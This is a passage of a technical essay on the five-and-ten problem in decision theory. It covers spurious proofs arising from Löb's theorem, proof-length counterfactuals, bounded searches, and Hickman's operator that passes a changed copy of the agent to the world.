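The assumption changes A's output but keeps the code that makes A return 5, so it is an outer-only override in logical form. When a program runs under such an override, the forced value and the computed value are in different variables, and U can compare them. In a formal system, A() is a single number wherever it appears. Both `prediction` and `choice` therefore equal 5 according to the code and 10 according to the assumption, and the payoff depends on which premise we happen to use:

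| Value of `prediction` | Value of `choice` | Derived payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5, from the code | 10, from the assumption | 0 |
| 5, from the code | 5, from the code | 5 |
| 10, from the assumption | 10, from the assumption | 10 |

The five-and-ten problem has the same difficulty, even though its U compares nothing and never returns 0. From A() = 5 and A() = 10 it follows that 10 = 5, and subtracting 5 from both sides gives 5 = 0. Then:

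```
U()  =  A()  =  10  =  5 + 5  =  0 + 0  =  0
```

So "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" is a theorem. A payoff of $1,000,000 is just as easy to derive, since 1,000,000 is 200,000 × 5 and therefore also 0. Anything follows from a contradiction, which logicians call the principle of explosion.

This can also happen to an agent that is still deliberating. Its code is a search whose result it doesn't yet know, so it doesn't start with the premise A() = 5, but it can derive that premise using Löb's theorem before it has decided.

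### The spurious proof

Demski and Garrabrant give this agent and world, which refer to each other by quining:

```
def A():
    look, up to a time limit, for a proof that
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10, and x > y
    if there is one:
        return 5
    return 10

def U():
    if A() == 10:
        return 10
    if A() == 5:
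        return 5
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. Given enough time to search, it finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though U pays out whichever bill the agent chooses.

Let P be the sentence that would justify this choice:

P = (A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0).

As before, □P means "P has a proof in PA". For now, assume that the agent searches long enough to find any proof that exists. PA can then prove each of these lines:

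```
1.  A() = 5 → U() = 5                    from U's code
2.  A() = 5 → (A() = 10 → U() = 0)       false antecedent
3.  A() = 5 → P                          from 1 and 2
4.  □P → A() = 5                         from A's search rule
5.  □P → P                               from 4 and 3
6.  P                                    from 5, by Löb's theorem
```

Line 2 holds because A returns only one value. If that value is 5, then "A() = 10" is false, and a false statement implies every statement, including that the payoff is 0. Line 4 uses the agent's search rule. If P has a proof, the search finds it and returns 5, because 5 is greater than 0. Together these lines show that if P has a proof, then P is true, which is the condition Löb's theorem requires. P therefore has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

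The payoffs hardly matter in this argument. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a forum post that goes through the proof line by line, reduces the agent's rule to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". As a program, this is:

```
def A():
    if PA proves "A() = 5":
        return 5
    return 10
```

Here a proof of "A() = 5" would make that sentence true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists and the agent returns 5. Demski and Garrabrant's agent compares payoffs and this one doesn't, but both in effect follow the same rule.

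### Where Löb's theorem comes from

The surprising step is from line 5 to line 6, and its proof relies on self-reference. *Löb's Theorem*, a 2016 paper on formalising the result, introduces the argument with the joke sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it says holds, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence says. The sentence is therefore true, so Santa Claus exists.

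The joke fails in mathematics because a formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. It can define provability, however, so we can use the quine method to build a sentence L meaning "If L is provable, then P".

The proof also needs three facts about provability, which the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* calls the Hilbert-Bernays-Löb conditions:

```
C1.  if PA proves S, then PA proves □S
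C2.  PA proves  □(S → T) → (□S → □T)
C3.  PA proves  □S → □□S
```

C1 says that PA can confirm any proof it has. C2 says that PA can put two proofs together, and C3 is the statement of C1 inside PA. The derivation is then:

```
a.  L ↔ (□L → P)             by the construction of L
b.  □L → □(□L → P)           from a, by C1 and C2
c.  □L → (□□L → □P)          from b, by C2
d.  □L → □□L                 by C3
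e.  □L → □P                  from c and d
f.  □P → P                   the theorem's assumption
g.  □L → P                   from e and f
h.  L                        from g and a
i.  □L                       from h, by C1
j.  P                        from g and i
```

For the five-and-ten agent, line f is line 5 of the spurious proof. Inserting this derivation there completes the proof of P, apart from routine checks of what the two programs do.

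A designer could block the argument only by giving up one of the three conditions or the ability to form sentences like L. Most formal models of agents assume more than these conditions, which makes the problem worse. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, widely used in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences. A logic of knowledge, for example, normally assumes that whatever an agent knows is true. This means assuming □P → P for every P, so Löb's argument proves every sentence, including false ones. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this. PA avoids it too, because it proves □P → P only for particular sentences, and the five-and-ten agent's search rule creates one such case.

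### Why the agent never finds a mistake

P is true. Its first half is correct because the agent takes the $5, and its second half is true because the antecedent is false. PA also proves "if A() = 10, then U() = 10" directly from U's code. This doesn't contradict the second half of P. Together they imply that A does not return 10, which is also true. Checking the proof would therefore find no errors.

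Experience doesn't correct the error either. The agent expects $5 and gets $5, and it never tests its absurd prediction about taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant describe the error as stable because further learning or thought doesn't remove it. More thought can even cause it, since an agent that stops searching before it finds the spurious proof takes the $10.

People can also make strange predictions about actions they won't take. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows they will take the $10 and, when asked what would happen if they took the $5, answers that they would have to be blind. This absurd prediction does no harm because it is about the less valuable bill. The formal agent takes the $5 because its absurd prediction is about the $10.

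*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) traces the problem to the comparison between actions. A proved conditional statement about the action an agent takes has a true antecedent, so the payoff it gives is correct. A statement about an action the agent rejects has a false antecedent, so it is true whatever payoff it gives. An agent that compares two actions has to rely on a statement of each kind.

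An agent that only wants a good enough result can avoid comparing the bills. Suppose it takes a bill as soon as it proves that taking that bill yields at least $7. It can prove this for the $10. If its proof system is sound, it can't prove this for the $5, because it would then take the $5 and receive less than $7, making the proved statement false.

No practical agent could be a perfect maximiser, but Fallenstein shows that the problem also affects a much more realistic design, which he calls a "meliorizer". A meliorizer has a fallback action and switches to another action only if it proves that the other one is better. Demski and Garrabrant's agent has this design, with the $10 as the fallback.

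Soares and Fallenstein's evaluator, which looks for provable payoffs from the highest down, avoids the comparison in another way. It can misjudge a program that always returns "Low", but when the agent is the evaluator itself, it takes the action it recommends, so the conditional it proved has a true antecedent and it gets the expected payoff. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with $10, finds a proof that taking the $10 bill yields $10, and takes the bill. The method has a major practical drawback because it must determine whether a proof exists, which no ordinary program can always do.

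### A supplier of valid proofs

The spurious proof doesn't have to come from the agent's own search. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, describes an agent that receives a proof from elsewhere and checks it carefully before acting. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which researchers often model with agents that search for proofs.) With our two bills, the programs are:

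```
def U():
    if A(Q()) == 5:
        return 5
    return 10

def A(proof):
    if proof is a valid proof, for some a and u, that
        "A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u":
        return a
    decide in some other way
```

The agent acts on a proof only if the proof shows that one bill is at least as good as the other. The program Q supplies the proof. Like a quine, the proof can't contain its own full text, so it refers to itself with the short expression `Q()`, which produces the proof when it runs.

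Slepnev then defines a statement X and makes Q search for it:

```
X    =  "A(Q()) = 5 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 5 → U() ≤ 5"
Q()  =  go through all proofs in order and return the first proof of X
```

X mentions Q, and Q contains the text of X, so each needs a description of the other. The double recursion theorem allows this.

Suppose X has a proof. Q will eventually find it and pass it to A. A verifies the proof and returns 5, so U returns 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its antecedent is false. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable. Q therefore halts with a valid proof, and A takes the $5.

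A's other way of making decisions doesn't protect it, because A never gets to use it. Checking the proof carefully doesn't help either, because the proof is valid. Q causes the bad decision by returning one particular proof and ignoring all others. A different proof searcher could use the same method to make the agent take the $10. Slepnev concludes that returning only valid arguments isn't enough to make a proof searcher safe for an agent to use, because valid arguments can make the agent choose arbitrary actions.

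### The order of the search

Q is malicious by design, and Demski and Garrabrant's agent is also biased. The agent acts on a proof that the $5 is better and ignores a proof that the $10 is better. They admit they "slightly cheated" here. If we swapped the two bills in the agent's code, the same derivation would make it take the $10.

A fairer agent would look for a proof of any comparison between the bills and act on the first one it found. If it checked short proofs first, it would take the $10 in the plain five-and-ten problem, because the direct proof that the $10 is worth more is only a few lines long.

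*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* uses this possibility to challenge the derivation. According to line 4, the agent returns 5 if P is provable. But the agent might first find a proof that favours the $10 and stop before reaching the proof of P. To establish line 4, it would have to prove that no opposing proof comes earlier, which it can't do in general.

This objection is correct for the fairer agent. Line 4 needs an additional premise about the order of the search, so the six lines above are not a complete proof. The objection doesn't apply to Demski and Garrabrant's original agent, which keeps searching after it finds an honest proof. The post already addresses a reply like this, saying that an agent looking only for P is odd and could never output $10. That would be true if the agent searched forever, but Demski and Garrabrant's agent has a time limit and takes the $10 if it finds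 no suitable proof in time.

The logic that both kinds of agent depend on is not in doubt. *Löb's Theorem* formalises several versions of the theorem in the proof assistant Agda, and Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalised the related arguments about cooperating programs in Lean, another proof assistant. The objection shows that the result depends on how the agent searches for proofs. Normally, the order of a proof search affects only how soon a program finds a theorem. Here, the order is part of A's code and the theorems are about A, so changing the order can change which statements are provable.

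A designer might therefore make the agent fair, have it look for short proofs first, and expect the honest proof to win. This works in the plain problem but becomes less reliable as the world gets more complicated. Slepnev's example adds a long computation to the branch of U that pays $10:

```
def U():
    if A() == 5:
        return 5
    run a computation that takes a billion steps
    return 10
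```

Every agent program still gets the same payoff as before. But a genuine proof that the $10 bill pays $10 now has to deal with the computation, which means following all billion steps if there is no shortcut. The spurious proof stays about the same length, because it uses only the branch that pays $5. Its claim about the $10 bill relies on the false antecedent, so it would be equally valid whatever the $10 branch contained.

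So an agent that first considers actions likely to have short proofs may consider the $5 first and find the spurious proof. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about any world that behaves like the original but is harder to predict. Neither text proves this for every fair search order, so the argument gives a reason to distrust short proofs but doesn't show that all such agents fail.

Slepnev adds that if the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, taking the $5 would be right, but the agent might still take it because of the spurious proof. A test that examined only the agent's choices would not reveal the fault.

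### Judging a what-if by the length of its proof

Despite these problems, proof length might help to distinguish good what-if statements from bad ones. In the plain five-and-ten problem, "if A() = 10, then U() = 10" has a very short proof, while proving "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" requires Löb's theorem. Scott Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not ψ", then ψ is what would happen if φ were true.

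*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes this with a variant of the five-and-ten problem. With our bills, it is:

```
def U():
    if A() == 10:
        if PA is consistent:
            return 10
        return 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10":
        return 10
    return 5
```

These are definitions in logic, and no program can carry out either test in full. PA is consistent, so the sensible answer is that taking the $10 bill would yield $10. But PA can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is the special case of Löb's theorem where P is a contradiction.

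PA does prove that taking the $10 bill yields nothing. To see how, reason inside PA and suppose the opposite, that A() = 10 and U() is not 0:

1. By U's code, PA must be consistent, because otherwise the payoff would be 0.
2. By A's code, the agent's search must have succeeded, so PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10".
3. PA can confirm that the search succeeded, so it also proves "A() = 10", and therefore "U() = 10".
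4. Since PA is consistent, it can't also prove "A() = 10 → U() = 0", which would give U() = 0.
5. So PA can't refute the supposition we started from, which means that PA plus this supposition is consistent.

PA plus the supposition has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. The supposition therefore contradicts PA, so PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 0".

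PA doesn't prove that the payoff would be anything other than 0. If PA were inconsistent, the agent's search would succeed trivially, and the agent would take the $10 and get nothing. PA can't rule this case out. The agent's search fails, and the agent takes the $5.

By the conjecture's standard, then, the agent would have received nothing for taking the $10 bill, and arithmetic would have been inconsistent. According to the post, the proof goes wrong when it assumes that the agent took the $10 and infers that the agent's search must have succeeded. The inference is logically valid, but the search causes the action, so the proof reasons backwards from effect to cause. Drescher's agent made the same kind of inference about action A6. On a causal graph, cutting the action off from its causes prevents this inference, but the post says that there is not yet a good equivalent for logical proofs.

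The original five-and-ten proof also contains this inference, in a less obvious form. Line 4 is the statement that if P is provable, A returns 5. Its contrapositive is that if A does not return 5, for example because it returns 10, P is not provable. Assuming an action therefore implies something about what the agent's search could have found.

The counterexample also has a version in which A searches only for proofs up to length n. The bad statement then has a proof whose length grows only with the logarithm of n. The statement "A() = 10 → U() = 10" is also provable, since one can run the agent, see that it returns 5, and conclude that the statement holds because its antecedent is false. But any proof of it must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken the $10. The bad statement can therefore have a far shorter proof.

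*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to save the idea by assuming two contradictory premises, that the agent takes the $10 and that PA is consistent, and comparing the lengths of the proofs for different payoffs. A payoff of $10 follows in a few steps from U's code. The proof of a payoff of 0 is longer because it has to use Gödel's theorem, so the method gives the sensible answer. Similarly, a mathematician might reason for some time about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because it takes many steps to reach a contradiction. But an update at the top of the post reports a counterexample to this version as well.

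### Limited searches and uncertain agents

The derivation assumed that the agent would find any proof that exists, which no real agent could do. The problem can remain even when the search is limited, because Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded searches that applies here.

Let Aₖ be the five-and-ten agent with its search limited to proofs of at most k symbols, and let Pₖ be the statement P about that agent. Write □ₖPₖ for "Pₖ has a proof of at most k symbols". For every k, the earlier argument gives

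□ₖPₖ → Pₖ,

because a proof within the limit would make the agent take the $5. Critch's theorem says that if PA proves this for all k above some threshold, then PA proves Pₖ itself for all k above a possibly higher threshold. The theorem allows limits other than k, provided that they grow sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k.

The logarithm matters because the agent has to find the proof within its own limit. One general proof of fixed length covers every large k. To apply it to a particular agent, we have to write down k, which takes about log k symbols, or seven digits for a limit of one million. As k increases, the limit grows much faster than the proof, so an agent with a high enough limit finds the proof and takes the $5, while one whose limit is too low to find such a proof takes the $10.

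In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that infinite computing resources do not cause this kind of behaviour, and suspects that it could appear in many reasoning systems outside formal logic. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019), says that the theorem applies to formal verification software and theorem provers.

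A designer can't work out from the theorem which limits are safe. Levine lists as open problems how much longer the proof of P can be than the proof of □P → P, and what the explicit threshold is even for two simple cooperating programs. In practice, the agent's search method also matters. A program that tried every string of symbols in turn would take impossibly long to find even a modest proof, honest or spurious, but a more capable theorem prover could find both kinds.

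Uncertainty is another proposed remedy. The cosmic ray example showed that uncertainty about the action can leave the agent with the wrong conditional probabilities, and uncertainty about the world doesn't reliably help either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent with 95% confidence that it is in a five-and-ten problem can have the usual trouble within that 95%. Suppose it accepts the spurious payoff there and expects the correct $10 in the other 5% of cases. Its estimates are then:

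```
take the $10:   0.95 × 0  +  0.05 × 10  =  $0.50
take the $5:    0.95 × 5  +  0.05 × 5   =  $5.00
```

It still takes the $5. To change the decision, its confidence in the spurious case would have to fall below 50%.

### The same loss in matched bills

The proof-searching agent also loses money in matched bills. If A returns 5, the prediction and the choice are both 5, so line 1 of the derivation still holds, and the other lines don't depend on how U works. With enough time to search, the agent gets these results:

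| Problem | True payoff if A returns 5 | Is there a proof that 5 is better? | Agent returns | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten | $5 | Yes | 5 | $5 |
| Matched bills | $5 | Yes | 5 | $5 |
| Mismatched bills | $0 | No | 10 | $0 |

In mismatched bills, an agent that found a proof that the $5 is better would take the $5 and get nothing. The proof would have to assign the $5 its correct payoff of 0 and the $10 a lower payoff, but no payoff is lower than 0. The agent therefore finds no such proof and takes the $10, which is also worth nothing in this problem.

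But matched bills can produce the bad outcome without Löb's theorem. U contains a line that pays nothing when the agent's output differs from the self-model's, so if the self-model outputs 5, overriding only the outer output gives the $10 bill a score of 0. U would pay nothing for the same reason if a hardware fault changed the agent's final output from 5 to 10.

In the five-and-ten problem, no line of U returns 0, and if the same fault occurred there, the agent would receive $10. The spurious proof therefore gives the wrong answer even to the question that an outer-only override answers correctly. Taking the $5 is also not a fixed point of the best response in this problem, so an agent that ran the override would recover from a mistaken belief that it was going to take the $5. An agent that relies on the proof does not recover from that belief.

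The two failures therefore need different repairs. Making the simulation's output change with the final choice is enough to fix matched bills, but it doesn't help the proof-searching agent, because A() already has the same value everywhere in the proof. That agent's repair must address line 4, either by removing A's code from the axioms or by changing the search rule so that proving an action no longer leads the agent to take it.

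## Passing the changed agent to itself

The proof-searching agent takes the $5 because its what-if statements are about itself. It asks what would follow from "A() = 10", which its own code may make false. It can avoid this by asking about a different program, a copy of itself changed to take the $10. It puts the copy in its own place in the world and works out what the copy earns. This question has a definite answer because the copy does take the $10.

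JoshuaOSHickman, a software engineer, proposed this on LessWrong to solve a technical problem with programs that prove things about their own output. Hickman's later restatement, *A Rephrasing Of and Footnote To An Embedded Agency Proposal*, motivates it with the example of a professor who wonders whether to slash his own tyres. He reasons that he is sensible, so if he slashed them, he must have had an excellent reason, such as having driven into a river and needing the air inside them. This reasoning makes a terrible action look good, much as Drescher's agent overvalued action A6. A real professor would ask what would happen to someone just like him who had already made the choice, without considering why they made it.

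### The operator line by line

In Hickman's set-up, an agent takes two inputs: a program to treat as itself, and a label for the decision it faces. The world takes an agent as input and passes the agent to itself. The five-and-ten problem becomes:

```
def U(actor):
    return actor(actor, "bill")
```

The operator, which Hickman calls CounterfactuallyDoing, looks like this in Python:

```
def counterfactually_doing(old_agent, where, action):
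    def new_agent(self, situation):
        if situation == where:
            return action
        return old_agent(new_agent, situation)
    return new_agent
```

The first line takes an agent, the label of one decision, and an action. The second begins defining a new agent, which has the same two inputs as any other. The next two lines are the override, which returns the action at the chosen decision without running any of the old code. At every other decision, the fifth line runs the old agent but passes it `new_agent` as its self. If the old code then reasons about its own behaviour, it reasons about an agent whose choice at `where` is already fixed. The last line returns the new agent without running it.

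The agent program uses the operator once for each bill:

```
def A(self, situation):
    take_5  = counterfactually_doing(self, situation, 5)
    take_10 = counterfactually_doing(self, situation, 10)
    look, up to a time limit, for a proof that
        "U(take_5) = x and U(take_10) = y"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10, and x > y
    if there is one:
        return 5
    return 10
```

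Hickman deliberately keeps the bias of Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which acts only on a proof that the $5 is better, to show that the repair works despite it. In the five-and-ten problem, the two payoffs are:

```
U(take_5)   =  take_5(take_5, "bill")    =  5
U(take_10)  =  take_10(take_10, "bill")  =  10
```

Neither calculation runs A. Unless PA is inconsistent, it can't prove that the $5 is better, so A returns 10.

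Löb's theorem no longer produces a spurious proof. The old what-if statements were conditionals, and a conditional about taking the $10 was true whenever the agent took the $5. The new ones are equations about two fixed programs. A proof of "U(take_5) = 5 and U(take_10) = 0" would still make A return 5, but the theorem also needs A's returning 5 to make that sentence true, and it doesn't.

The order of the search also stops mattering, because each equation has only one provable payoff. In Slepnev's world, the billion-step computation before the $10 could still make the genuine proof too long to find, but there would be no short spurious proof to find instead, so the agent would fall back on its default. If its default were the $5, it would miss the $10 because it lacked a proof, and a longer search could correct that.

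### Matched bills, with and without the original's name

For matched bills, the world calls `actor` twice:

```
def U(actor):
    prediction = actor(actor, "bill")
    choice = actor(actor, "bill")
    return choice if choice == prediction else 0
```

Both calls run the changed agent at the same decision, so take_5 earns $5 and take_10 earns $10. In mismatched bills, both earn nothing. The all-calls override gives the same payoffs, but here the evaluator doesn't have to search U for calls to A, because whoever wrote `actor` in both lines had already found them.

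Now change one line, so that the simulator names the original agent:

```
def U(actor):
    prediction = A(A, "bill")
    choice = actor(actor, "bill")
    return choice if choice == prediction else 0
```

When the actor is A itself, this world runs exactly as before. But if A returns 5, then take_10 faces a prediction of 5 and earns nothing:

| Agent in the world | Prediction | Choice | Payoff |
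|---|---|---|---|
| take_5 | 5 | 5 | $5 |
| take_10 | 5 | 10 | $0 |

The Löb argument applies here too. Let P be the sentence "U(take_5) = 5 and U(take_10) = 0". If P has a proof and A searches for long enough, A finds the proof and returns 5. The prediction is then 5, which makes both halves of P true. So by Löb's theorem P is provable, and A takes the $5. This time neither half of P is true merely because of a false antecedent, since take_10 really would earn nothing.

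If U contained a copy of A's source code instead of A's name, the effect would be the same. The operator controls what happens inside the agent it builds, and the world program determines where that agent goes.

### Labels, counters and repeated decisions

Another form of the repair, from the same forum discussions, numbers the agent's decisions with a counter. At decision n, the agent considers one copy of itself for each action. Each copy starts in the state the agent was created in and follows the same code, except that on reaching decision n it immediately takes its assigned action. If the agent can prove that one copy has the highest expected payoff, it takes that copy's action.

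The numbers matter when a problem repeats. Suppose the agent faces the five-and-ten problem ten times and normally takes the $10. To evaluate taking the $5 in round 3, it imagines a copy that does so and takes the $10 in every other round, for a total of $95 against the usual $100. If all ten rounds had the same label, the override would change all of them, so the agent would compare $50 with $100 and could not consider changing just one round.

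For matched bills, the numbering determines which override the agent applies. If the counter restarts with each run, the prediction and the choice are both decision 1. Changing decision 1 changes both, so the $10 bill is worth $10. If the counter carries over between runs, the prediction is decision 1 and the choice is decision 2. If the agent's code returns 5, changing only decision 2 leaves the prediction at 5, so the $10 bill is worth nothing.

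Hickman's labels come from the world, so they don't depend on how many decisions the agent has already made. They can also give the two runs different names. Suppose matched bills labels the prediction "first" and the choice "second", and the agent is at "first". The copy that takes the $10 there still has to decide what to do at "second". It runs the old code, but with itself as the self, so it knows that its first answer is 10:

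```
first = 5:     second = 5 earns $5     second = 10 earns $0      →  picks 5
first = 10:    second = 5 earns $0     second = 10 earns $10     →  picks 10
```

The agent at "first" therefore compares $5 with $10 and picks the $10. If the operator had passed the original agent as the self, the code running at "second" would have treated the first answer as still open.

In *Exploring Decision Theories With Counterfactuals and Dynamic Agent Self-Pointers*, Hickman extends the method to ten rounds. The agent returns its choice and the changed agent, which the world uses from then on. Hickman calls this a precommitment, meaning that the agent rewrites itself to settle a particular decision. By round 2, its choice in round 1 is already part of its code.

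The operator as written has a fault that appears once a problem has three decisions. Let `one` be the original agent with decision 1 fixed, and let `both` be `one` with decision 2 fixed as well. At decision 3, the calls are:

```
both(both, 3)  →  one(both, 3)  →  A(one, 3)
```

The agent `one` receives `both` as its self, ignores it, and passes on its own name. A then reasons about an agent whose second decision is still open. To settle that decision, A has to consider the third, which leads back to the second. An agent that evaluated its options by running U would never finish, and one that searched for proofs would again be reasoning about a search that refers to itself.

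Passing `self` instead of `new_agent` in the fifth line of the operator removes the fault. The last call then becomes `A(both, 3)`, which keeps both fixed decisions. With a single override, the two versions behave identically because the world always passes the actor to itself, but Hickman's ten-round example needs the correction.

Even the corrected version takes a lot of computation. If the agent works out payoffs by running the ten-round world, each extra round triples the number of runs, because every open decision starts two more runs in which the remaining decisions are open. If the agent searches for proofs instead, it can predict that a later decision will fall to the default only by proving that a later search will find nothing. The obvious proof goes through that search step by step and is far longer than the search limit allows.

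### Taking the agent's code out of the axioms

A third version changes the axioms and leaves the agent program alone. It appeared as a comment in the discussion of numbered decisions. For each bill x, the agent reasons from U's code and the statement "A() = x", which replaces the definition of A:

```
def A():
    for x in 5, 10:
        axioms = arithmetic, the code of U, and "A() = x"
        value[x] = the y for which these axioms prove "U() = y"
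    return the x with the highest value[x]
```

The earlier agent added "A() = 10" to axioms that already included A's code. Here, the axioms no longer include that code, so nothing contradicts the assumption. For the $10 bill in the five-and-ten problem, the axioms describe A as a program that returns 10, and the only payoff that can be proved from them is $10. In matched bills, `prediction` and `choice` are both A(), so both become 10 and the payoff is again $10.

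This loses the main attraction of reasoning with proofs, which was that an agent could find disguised copies of itself without anyone pointing them out. Suppose matched bills uses a rewritten version of A, called B, to make its prediction. With A's code among the axioms, PA may be able to prove that B() = A(). Without it, A() is only a symbol with an assigned value, and the axioms don't connect it with B. The prediction is whatever B's code computes, so if B returns 5, the $10 bill is worth nothing.

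So the agent has to use its code to recognise its copies, but drop the code to imagine a different choice. It could first prove B() = A() from the full axioms and then keep that equation when it drops the code, but it would need a rule for which theorems to keep. If the agent returns 5, A() = 5 also follows from the full axioms, and keeping that theorem would bring the contradiction back.

### Whether this is causal decision theory

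Fixing one choice and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged resembles the `do` operator on a causal graph, and Hickman accepts that the two correspond. A critic could therefore object that the repair is causal decision theory in another form and will fail wherever that theory fails.

The mechanism is causal, but the answers depend on what the world passes to the agent. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor calls `actor` at the same label as the final decision, the operator gives $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. If the predictor runs a stored copy of A instead, taking both boxes scores $1,000 more whatever the copy returns. A causal decision theorist would insist on the second model, but the operator works equally well with either.

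The absent-minded driver problem is a harder test. A driver passes two identical turnings and can't tell which one he has reached. Turning off at the first pays $0, turning off at the second pays $4, and driving past both pays $1. If the driver always goes straight on, changing only his second decision gives $4. No deterministic driver can earn this, because one who turns off at the second turning would have turned off at the first. If the two turnings share a label, the operator changes both decisions and correctly gives $0 for turning off and $1 for going on. But it inserts only definite actions, so it misses the best policy, which is to turn off with probability 1/3 at each turning and earns $1.33 on average.

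Hickman argues that several decision theories can use the operator. For an updateless agent, for example, one could ignore the current situation, add precommitments for every possible situation, and then ask the resulting agent what to do now. Hickman also considers the formula of functional decision theory identical or very close to a use of the operator, and thinks changing the agent is simpler than the "surgery on world models" in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. It is simpler, but mainly because the function U(actor) already contains the information that their graph has to supply.

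### Opponents that read the code

The changed agent returns a constant at the decision in question. This makes no difference to a world that only runs the agent and uses its output, but an opponent that reads the agent's source code can see the constant.

In *A Rephrasing*, Hickman tests the operator in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a design associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski and Garrabrant worked. This opponent cooperates only if its own cooperation is what makes the other agent cooperate. A program that always cooperates fails the test, because it would cooperate anyway. With the earlier payoffs, the results are:

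| Program the opponent reads | Opponent's move | Program's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Agent changed to cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| Agent changed to defect | Defect | 1 |
| Program that cooperates only if the opponent will | Cooperate | 2 |

The operator produces only the agents in the top two rows, so an agent that relies on it finds that the opponent defects whatever the agent does. The agent therefore defects, although conditional cooperation would have earned 2. Hickman concedes this. Levine's two programs cooperate because a proof of cooperation makes itself true. An agent that evaluates only constant versions of itself gives up all such self-fulfilling proofs. This helps it in the five-and-ten problem, but it also loses useful proofs like the one Levine's programs rely on.

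Hickman notes that the result depends on how the opponent reasons. A more sophisticated opponent might prove that its willingness to cooperate with the constant agent is the reason it meets a cooperating agent. Proving this would take very specific assumptions about the opponent's design, so Hickman instead adds the general assumption that agents that read each other's code should not distinguish between a precommitted choice and one the other agent makes by deliberating.

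Hickman supports the assumption by arguing that if an opponent defects against anyone who has precommitted to cooperate, nobody has a reason to precommit. The opponent will then never meet a program that always cooperates, which is the most agreeable partner possible. Hickman instead suggests an opponent that cooperates if the other agent would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, and defects otherwise. This opponent cooperates with copies of itself and defects against programs that always defect.

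Against Hickman's opponent, the operator gives the right answer if the check and the real game have the same label:

```
agent changed to cooperate:   passes the check,  opponent cooperates,  payoff 2
agent changed to defect:      fails the check,   opponent defects,     payoff 1
```

The agent cooperates and gets 2. The outcome changes if it can tell the check from the game. An agent that treats the check as the real game will defect against the unconditional cooperator, since 3 is better than 2, and so will fail the check. An agent that recognises the check can cooperate there, defect in the real game, and get 3. Hickman says that the set-up doesn't let an agent distinguish a simulation from the real question. The suggestion depends on this as much as on the opponent's good will.

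An agent's designer also can't impose the assumption on other agents. It effectively requires them to respond to what a program does, not how it decides. Hickman calls the constraint "quite restrictive" and grants that a powerful predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem might not satisfy it. Hickman therefore presents the operator as one possible resolution and expects any alternative to need its own added constraint.

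### Who writes the world as a function of the agent

The operator works only if the world is a function of the agent. Demski and Garrabrant wrote their universe as U(), a program with no inputs that calls A by name. Hickman writes it as U(actor), which takes the agent as an input. This small change is the step Demski and Garrabrant call "most of the work".

Matched bills has two calls to A, so there are four ways to turn it into a function of an actor. If the original agent returns 5, they give these values:

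| Calls that become `actor` | Value of 5 | Value of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $5 | $5 |
| The prediction only | $5 | $0 |
| The choice only | $5 | $0 |
| Both | $5 | $10 |

All four functions pay $5 when the actor is the original agent, so running the actual program can't show which one is right. Only the function in the bottom row makes the $10 bill look better.

This difficulty is easy to overlook because the person posing a decision problem stands outside it and can try one agent after another, while an agent inside the problem sees only the world in which it makes its actual choice.

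Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that there are no correct what-if values and that agents simply invent them. But they think this leaves the main question open, because people do something when they decide, and it works. For example, people take the $10 without difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to isolate a confusion about the consequences of actions that remains even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum. They don't mean it as a warning that intelligent machines will be troubled by knowing their own actions.

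They describe the five-and-ten problem as cutting one "you-shaped piece" out of the world. Problems like Newcomb's contain several pieces of roughly that shape. An agent might treat exact copies as fully under its control and assume its control drops off sharply for less similar programs, but they don't know how to make this precise. In matched bills, such a rule would select the bottom row of the table for an exact copy. The rule would still need to cover cases where the simulator is only a rough model of the agent.

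Despite this objection, the operator does what Hickman claims when a programmer writes both the agent and the world, and so can decide where `actor` goes. It lets the agent prove things about its options without interference from proofs about itself. But an agent that has to discover its place in the world doesn't yet have the information the operator requires.

### Treating a copy as another agent

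A 2026 proposal would have the agent make the cut itself, by modelling copies of itself as outside parties. People can reason about actions they are certain not to take. Someone cooking dinner knows that they won't put a hand on the hot stove, but also knows what would happen if they did. Under the proposal, an agent could simulate its own hypothetical behaviour using its methods for predicting other agents. This would also cover its dealings with itself at other times, as when someone sets an alarm by guessing how sleepy they will be.

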